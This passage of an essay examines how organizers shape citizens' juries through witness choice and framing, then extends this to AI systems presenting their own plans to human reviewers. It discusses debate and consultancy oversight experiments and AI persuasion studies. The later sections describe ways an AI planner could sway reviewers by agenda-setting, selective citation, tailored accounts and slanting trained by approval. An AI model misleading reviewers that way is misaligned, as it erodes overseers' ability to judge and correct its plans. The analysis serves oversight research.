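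There are other plausible reasons for the "no". Carson writes that the government's publicity often seemed to sell the plan, so jurors arrived suspicious and facilitators had trouble reassuring them. The first day's talks explained how the royal commission had worked instead of what the state would build. Some jurors also wore red dots on their name tags to mean "no", and the foundation noted about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated. Manning thinks that people who dislike nuclear power were more likely to volunteer for three weekends. Carson says the recruitment was remarkably free of skews, but the organizers had matched jurors to the population by demography, not opinion. The Korean commission did match opinions, and doing the same for the jury would have helped settle this disagreement.

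Manning reports that jurors also repeatedly posted literature from the environmental group Friends of the Earth on the jury's online forum. When an organizer gives up control of the witness list, the best-organized jurors can influence the panel by taking over part of the briefing.

Oversight was weak too. A five-member advisory board was responsible for the jury's fairness, but it first met the foundation on the morning of the first jury, after the main decisions about the process. According to InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016), the board reported that the second jury's size had caused problems and criticized how the organizers had selected and managed witnesses. Carson thinks that there were too many layers of responsibility and that seven local juries of 40 to 50 people, followed by a joint meeting, would have worked better. According to Echo Education's *Should South Australia become the site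 of an international nuclear waste storage* (2016), the premier responded to the verdict by announcing a referendum.

Choosing experts is harder for jurors who know little about a technology than it was for these jurors, because they can't ask for an expert on a risk they have never heard of. The juries in New South Wales dealt with this by hearing the organizers' speakers first and choosing their own for the second day. By then they had some idea of what was missing, although the first speakers could also have influenced what they looked for. Juror choice also has a practical advantage, as Roberts and Lightbody found that witnesses were more likely to accept an invitation when the jurors had asked for them.

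### Independent review and jurors' ratings of bias

In January 2016 two citizens' juries in Manchester considered whether a National Health Service body should be able to create linked records from patients' files for research, and who should have access to them. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully and colleagues, 2018) describes more elaborate checks than most panels have had. Bias in favour of sharing was an obvious worry because the sponsors included a national institute for health informatics, a field that depends on such records.

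The oversight panel had three members, from national bodies concerned with confidentiality, bioethics and data protection. The organizers chose people who knew the subject and had no conflict of interest, rather than opponents, as on the Scottish panel. According to the panel's instructions, the Health e-Research Centre's *Citizens jury oversight panel brief* (2016), nobody can completely eliminate bias, and the members' task was to find it early enough for the organizers to correct it. They reviewed the design, the choice of witnesses, the questionnaires and the impartial witnesses' slides, and the organizers made some changes as a result. A trial day with seven members of the public exposed other faults.

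The review had two visible limits. Tully and colleagues do not list the advocates' slides among the documents the panel checked, although advocates have the most reason to stretch the evidence. The data protection regulator also supplied both a panel member and one of the two impartial witnesses, so a colleague of the witness helped judge whether the witness was impartial, though this is not evidence of unfairness.

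In the study by Tully and colleagues, two witnesses explained facts and the law on the first day. On the second, one witness argued for greater use of patient records, one argued for more patient control over them, and an ethicist gave arguments for both sides. At the end of each day, the jurors answered a questionnaire on whether the facilitators or anyone else had tried to influence them. Most reported no bias, but a few did, mainly questioning the witnesses' impartiality. One juror thought the difference in quality between presentations was deliberate manipulation. The paper doesn't give the exact number of jurors who reported bias.

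The organizers also selected jurors partly by their views on privacy, to match a national survey, so skewed selection is unlikely to explain the verdict. Each jury had 17 members. By the end, 33 of the 34 jurors supported using records for research, and 24 wanted patients to be able to opt out. Seventeen had become more willing to share data widely, and two had moved towards favouring more patient control. This shift favoured the sponsors' interests. Steering would produce such a shift, but so would learning about benefits that most people had never considered.

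The two juries heard the same witnesses, but the first voted 17 to 0 to let the health service create the records and the second voted 13 to 4. If the four opponents had been assigned to the juries at random, all four would have ended up in the same jury about one time in ten, so the difference could easily be chance. Tully and colleagues say that paired juries reduce bias and validate the outcome. Pairing shows whether a verdict depends on who sits on the jury, but it can't reveal a slant in the evidence, because a slanted witness list would push both juries the same way.

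According to the Health e-Research Centre, the organizers published their design documents and noted which ones the oversight panel had reviewed. Organizers of later juries on sharing health data in the pandemic gave their own oversight panel nearly the same brief. NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Data Sharing in a Pandemic Citizens' Juries* adds that panel members may also point out gaps in the material, which jurors' questionnaires are likely to miss.

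### Open nomination and published records

Open nomination lets people outside the organizing team propose witnesses. The first South Australian jury came close to this, since its 85 candidates had all made submissions to the royal commission. The French GM panel of 1998 also chose from people who had testified to an earlier inquiry, but a politician had decided whom that inquiry would hear. Open nomination makes it harder for an organizer to leave out a known critic. But the list will tend to favour organized groups, because people have to know about the process and have time to respond, and somebody still has to cut it to a number that the panel can hear. No published study appears to have tested whether open nomination changes verdicts.

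Publishing who the experts were and how organizers found them lets outsiders check the selection afterwards. Roberts and colleagues say in *Citizen assemblies must report on expert diversity and inclusion* that citizens' assemblies may hear more than 100 experts. Reports on these assemblies regularly describe the public participants, they say, but do not explain in detail how organizers chose the experts or the people who oversaw them. They recommend that organizers set diversity targets, publish anonymized demographic data, and report what kept people from taking part. Roberts and Lightbody had found that women were underrepresented among the witnesses in all ten of their cases.

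Roberts and colleagues expect diverse witnesses to bring in neglected experience and increase public trust. This is reasonable, but their article does not test it. An organizer could also meet every demographic target with witnesses who all favour the technology. To judge organizers' influence, it would be more useful to record each witness's position and employer, who nominated them, and which people the organizers approached without success. The Scottish researchers reported how many of their invitations failed, so readers know that availability decided much of the list.

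Publishing the rules in advance also gives panel members something to appeal to. *Testimonies of bias by members of the 2016 SA Nuclear Waste Jury* (2018), on the blog Equality by Lot, reports that a juror in South Australia accused the organizers of suppressing objections and of trying to control the witness selection in breach of their own published procedure. Without a written procedure, the juror could only have said that the selection felt unfair. Publishing such complaints may deter organizers from obvious favouritism, but it usually happens too late to help the panel concerned.

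### Evidence from 92 studies

There are few cases so far, and in most of them organizers tried several safeguards at once. *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens’ Assemblies?*, a conference paper by Jens Newig of Leuphana University in Germany, draws on a systematic review of 92 empirical studies of citizens' assemblies and similar panels. Its abstract reports substantial evidence that expert input influences both discussions and recommendations. Newig does not consider this a problem in itself. He thinks whether the influence becomes undue depends on the design of the process and its political context.

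The abstract lists framing, deference to authority, unequal information, agenda-setting and the role of facilitators as ways experts influence panels. These influences are stronger when time is short, the subject is highly technical, and the selection of experts is opaque or lacks diversity. When panels have more time to deliberate, hear from competing experts, and have neutral facilitators and protection for their autonomy, participants "consistently" show that they can judge expert claims for themselves.

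A panel on a new technology will often meet at least two of the conditions for strong influence, since the subject is technical and many events last only a day or two. The abstract does not give the number of the 92 studies that support each condition, the size of the effects, or the method the studies used to separate influence from learning. Well-funded organizers are also likely to provide more time, more experts and better facilitators, so it is hard to tell which of these protects a panel. The Finnish experiment with COVID-19 experts fits the pattern only partly, because its participants had one weekend and still showed no clear effect, though it was too small to rule out a moderate one. In the earlier abstract of *Scientific Expertise in Citizen Assemblies*, Newig called for more studies that compare panels in different political and cultural settings.

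### Deciding what counts as balance

Hearing from experts with opposing views is among the better-supported ways to limit organizers' influence, but someone still has to decide which views are represented. People involved in the South Australian jury used at least three standards. Manning expected equal numbers of experts for and against on each theme. The sticker vote gave jurors the witnesses they wanted, whatever the balance of views. Lawson wanted someone to answer each of the jurors' main questions. Each standard is defensible, but each would have produced a different list of witnesses, so both camps could sincerely call the same hearing biased.

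The question in South Korea had two possible answers, so it was natural to divide the debate into two camps. But treating the two national campaigns equally did not ensure fair treatment of everyone the decision affected, because some people's interests fitted neither camp well. The commission refused to give extra weight to residents near the reactors because it thought this would damage the panel's credibility. The Diplomat criticized the process for neglecting local voices and allowing too little time.

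Adding a neutral expert does not solve the problem. Roberts and Lightbody concede that neutral perspectives are "difficult to define and even more difficult to identify", and settle for people who are well informed but undecided. On a long-studied question, the well-informed people who are still undecided may be an unusual minority.

Equal time can also misstate the weight of the evidence. In the earlier example of a chemical for treating drinking water, the four considerations in favour of approval had a total weight of 7, and the four against had a total of 9. If panelists judged each side by how long its case took to present, the panel would be tied, and it would still be tied if the case against had a weight of 90. Real panelists also listen to the content, and equal time did not produce an even split in South Korea. But panelists who cannot follow the technical argument may well take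 two opposing experts as a sign that experts are evenly divided.

Leaving out the minority view also has drawbacks. At a climate change summit that the British government held in 2007, 152 citizens heard a government speaker for 20 minutes and speakers from business, trade unions, a consumer body and academia for five minutes each. The citizens also received Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, and Roberts and Lightbody note that there was no opposing argument. Leaving out sceptics of human-caused warming gave a more accurate picture of the science than giving them equal time would have. But the government was drafting a law on what Britain should do about climate change, and a panel could reasonably have wanted to hear from someone who thought the measures too costly or too weak.

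Many disputes about technology involve both questions of fact and questions of choice. Toxicologists may largely agree on whether a GM crop is safe to eat, and giving dissenters half the time would mislead a panel about expert opinion, but that agreement has no bearing on who should own the seeds. An organizer could allot time in proportion to expert opinion on the facts and give each side equal time on the choices. The Manchester juries came close to this by separating witnesses who explained the facts from witnesses who argued for a position.

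Someone must still decide which claims are settled facts, and organizers and campaigners will disagree about that too. The Korean commission left 12 disputed statements in the opponents' chapter, so participants may have read errors that stricter editing would have removed. But to correct them all, the commission would have had to judge the evidence itself, and it had given up much of that power by letting the two camps write the booklet.

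## AI systems that present their own plans to reviewers

Suppose a regional health authority asks an AI system for a plan to control a mosquito-borne disease. The system evaluates dozens of measures, recommends one, describes its risks and benefits, and cites supporting studies. A few officials then decide whether to approve the plan. They are in a similar position to a lay panel, because most of what they know about the plan comes from the system that proposed it.

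The system makes the same three choices as an organizer. It sets the agenda by choosing which measures the officials see. If it shows them its preferred plan beside two far more expensive alternatives, they can vote freely and will still choose the preferred plan. It frames the issue when it gives the risk as a yearly figure or as a total over the life of the plan. It chooses the witnesses when it cites some studies and leaves out others. It also answers the officials' questions, much as the organizers of the Scottish wind farm juries stayed on to answer questions about evidence they had arranged.

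All of this can happen without the system trying to deceive anyone. A system trained to win reviewers' approval might slant its descriptions, and one that summarizes carelessly might leave out the same facts. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a preprint on AI errors in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, cites a study of clinical summaries by language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The study found invented material in 1.47 percent of cases and omissions in 3.45 percent. The preprint also notes that a summary can reverse its source's meaning through what it omits, even if every statement in it is true, as in the example of the water treatment chemical.

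The lay panel research did not involve AI planners, so we can only infer that reviewers would depend on a planner's description as panelists depend on a briefing.

### Separating planners from evaluators

One response is to have one system write plans and another judge them. In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler argues for "open agencies" instead of a single opaque agent whose goals and plans are internal and possibly secret. In an open agency, people guide the work and delegate planning and implementation to AI systems with different roles. Some models generate proposals, and the agency tests these against predictive models. Drexler thinks that people must be able to understand the proposals, but that understanding how they were developed matters less.

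Separating the planner from the evaluator removes some of the planner's power. A planner cannot approve its own plan, and if several planners compete, none of them controls the whole list of options. An evaluator with its own predictive model may also find a side effect that the planner left out of its description.

Separating the evaluator from the planner achieves much less, though, if the evaluator has only the planner's description. An independent evaluator who added up the seven considerations that the water panel heard would have approved the chemical too. Testing plans against predictive models helps only if those models cover the missing fact. If nobody can read the process that generated the proposals, reviewers will struggle to learn which options the planners dropped and why.

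Evaluators could also share the planners' blind spots if developers trained both on similar data. This is an inference from Goven's argument about assumptions that both sides of a panel share. Critics of open agencies object that whichever component does the hard thinking will be as difficult to trust as a single agent. Defenders reply that developers can easily create conditions in which collusion between separate systems is fragile. Even if they are right, an evaluator that doesn't collude can still lack a fact it needs.

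### One adviser or two

Researchers have tested how well people judge advice from an AI system that knows more than they do. In a consultancy experiment, one AI adviser tries to persuade a less informed judge to accept an answer, and the judge can usually ask questions. In a debate experiment, two advisers argue for opposite answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats consultancy as a setting that can encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too readily.

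*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The AI advisers had the full text, and a tool marked the quotations that matched it. People either heard from a single adviser, which defended the wrong answer half the time, or read a debate between two advisers defending different answers. They answered 60 percent of the questions correctly without help, 78 percent with a single adviser and 88 percent after a debate.

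When people reached the wrong answer with a consultant, the most common reason was that the consultant was defending that answer and they failed to ask for the quotations that would have settled the question, not knowing to look for them. Letting people question the advisers during a debate did not make their answers more accurate. This is a reason to doubt Leino and colleagues' suggestion that writing their own questions protected the Finnish participants from the experts, although applying it to a panel is again an inference.

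Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. When the judges were AI systems, this raised their accuracy in debates but lowered it in consultancies, because consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used only AI judges, on nine tasks that included mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judges had the same information as the advisers, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone.

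Kenton and colleagues also tested a consultant that argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. This "open consultancy" is closer to the situation of an AI system recommending its own plan. The consultant was right on 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type of task, and judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second adviser argued the other side, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones.

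An invented example shows what this trade-off could mean for plans. Suppose 84 of every 100 plans are good, and reviewers approve 90 percent of all plans regardless of quality. They approve about 76 good plans and 14 bad ones. If an opposing adviser reduced approval to 80 percent of good plans and 50 percent of bad ones, the reviewers would approve about 67 good plans and 8 bad ones. They would make slightly more mistakes overall, but the adviser would be worth having if approving a bad plan does at least a third more harm than rejecting a good one.

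Two later experiments tested people on subjects closer to those that lay panels discuss. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, including mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Both teams asked people for an answer before and after they heard from the AI advisers.

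| Experiment with human judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (unread stories; "before" means without help) | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues (COVID-19 claims) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues (little-known technologies) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, consultancy moved many people toward the right answer and many away from it, which the average does not show. When people started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49 percent still had the right answer after a few minutes with that single adviser. When they started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75 percent corrected themselves, so true arguments had an advantage. Consultancy also made people with mainstream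 views more confident when they stayed wrong.

Debate did better mainly among people with mainstream views, whose final judgments were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Each of the 68 people judged several claims, so the 896 sessions provide less information than 896 independent ones would.

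The results from Carro and colleagues are the most relevant to panels on new technologies, but also the least certain. The percentages imply that 92 people judged after a debate and 80 after a consultancy. With groups of that size, the 9-point gap between their final scores is only about 1.2 standard errors. The debate group also began well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. People who are guessing may answer differently the second time, and that alone would move the group's score towards 50 percent. A return to 50 percent would account for about half of the gain.

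Another group in the same experiment makes the gain more believable. Its members went from 52 to 63 percent correct after reading a debate, although this rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests. They then discussed the question with one another for up to ten minutes, which had almost no effect on their accuracy (63.0 to 62.2 percent). Lay panels talk for much longer, but the Scottish juries also changed their views more on average while hearing evidence than while deliberating.

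Replacing the human reviewers with AI systems did not reliably help. In the tests by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 85 to 90 percent, but lowered that of another, Claude Sonnet 4, from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could have been due to chance. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent, and correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones. Panels that mixed different models did not show this pattern, so an open agency would have reason to use several kinds of evaluator.

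In all these experiments, the researchers chose the judge's question and the two possible answers. The results concern how an adviser describes a choice and what evidence it cites. They do not cover an adviser that decides which choices people see, which is the planner's equivalent of agenda-setting.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Studies of AI persuasion show which features of a description change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models that argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The most effective instruction, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points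 more persuasion.

The settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, fact-checks rated 62 percent of its claims as accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Models that made more claims apparently got more of them wrong.

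One method in this study resembles training a planner on its reviewers' approval. The researchers built a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies. With two openly available models, one small and one large, this method raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The study did not involve proposed plans, so applying the result to planners is an inference, but it shows that a system can become somewhat less accurate even when no one has asked it to mislead.

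*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026, later revised) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. In a test with real money, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

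The AI's advantage over the debaters came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Listeners were poor at spotting falsehoods, and whether they thought a persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false.

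Limiting the length of a planner's description, as panels limit each witness's time, might therefore protect reviewers. But a planner that can make only 12 claims must leave out more than one that can make 37, and it may leave out the considerations against its own plan. A reviewing body could let the planner write a short case and have someone else list what is missing.

The effects also faded. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, and in the 2025 study about 40 percent of the effect remained after one month. Reviewers who decide right after reading a plan would not benefit from this fading, and neither would panelists, who vote soon after the last witness. Waiting a few weeks might weaken the description's influence, but reviewers would also forget some of the facts.

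### Differences between reviewing a plan and sitting on a panel

Accuracy is a good measure in the consultancy and debate experiments because each question had a right answer. Some questions about the mosquito plan also have right answers, such as whether the insecticide still works on the local species. But whether to accept some harm to other insects in return for fewer infections is a matter of values, with no right answer to check against. The persuasion studies are closer to this kind of question because they dealt with political opinions. They show that an AI system can shift such judgments, but not which judgments were better.

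For questions of value, researchers could instead measure how much approval depends on the description, by randomly assigning reviewers one of two accurate descriptions of the same plan and comparing how often each group approves it. This would be much simpler to run than the equivalent experiment on lay panels, because an AI system can easily write many descriptions and each reviewer can vote alone. None of the experiments above did this.

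Reviewers of an AI system's plan may also be specialists, who could notice an omission that a lay panel would miss. An entomologist would probably ask about insecticide resistance even if the plan did not mention it. But the same entomologist may be a lay reader of the plan's legal or financial parts.

Experts do not always check sources, either. *Flow-by-Flow* describes an appeal in which neither the lawyer who cited nonexistent court cases nor the trial judge who relied on them in an order had caught the error. Peer reviewers at leading conferences have also missed fabricated references. Because these are known failures, they do not show how often specialists catch such errors, but looking up a citation is far easier than noticing that a risk has been left out.

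In the 2026 persuasion experiments, knowing more about an issue seems to have reduced AI's lead over human persuaders only a little, from 7.0 points among less knowledgeable people to 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. The more knowledgeable people were members of the public with some knowledge of a policy issue, so the figures are weak evidence about professional reviewers.

An AI planner can also write a different account of its plan for each reviewer, which no panel organizer has done on any scale. It could stress lower hospital costs to one official and the protection of poor districts to another, and every statement could be true. The nanotechnology experiments suggest that such choices matter, because different examples of the technology's uses appealed to people with different values.

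The direct evidence so far suggests that personalizing arguments has a small effect. In the 2025 study, giving models information about the person they were talking to added an average of 0.43 points of persuasion, and no method of personalizing added more than one point. However, those models were trying to change a general opinion in one short conversation. Choosing which facts about a complicated plan each reviewer hears might have a larger effect, but that is a guess based on the survey experiments on framing.

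The mixed groups in Druckman and Nelson's experiment suggest that officials would be less swayed by tailored accounts if they compared them than if they reviewed the plan separately. An authority could prevent tailoring by giving everyone the same written account and banning private conversations with the system, but reviewers would then all rely on a single briefing, as lay panels do.
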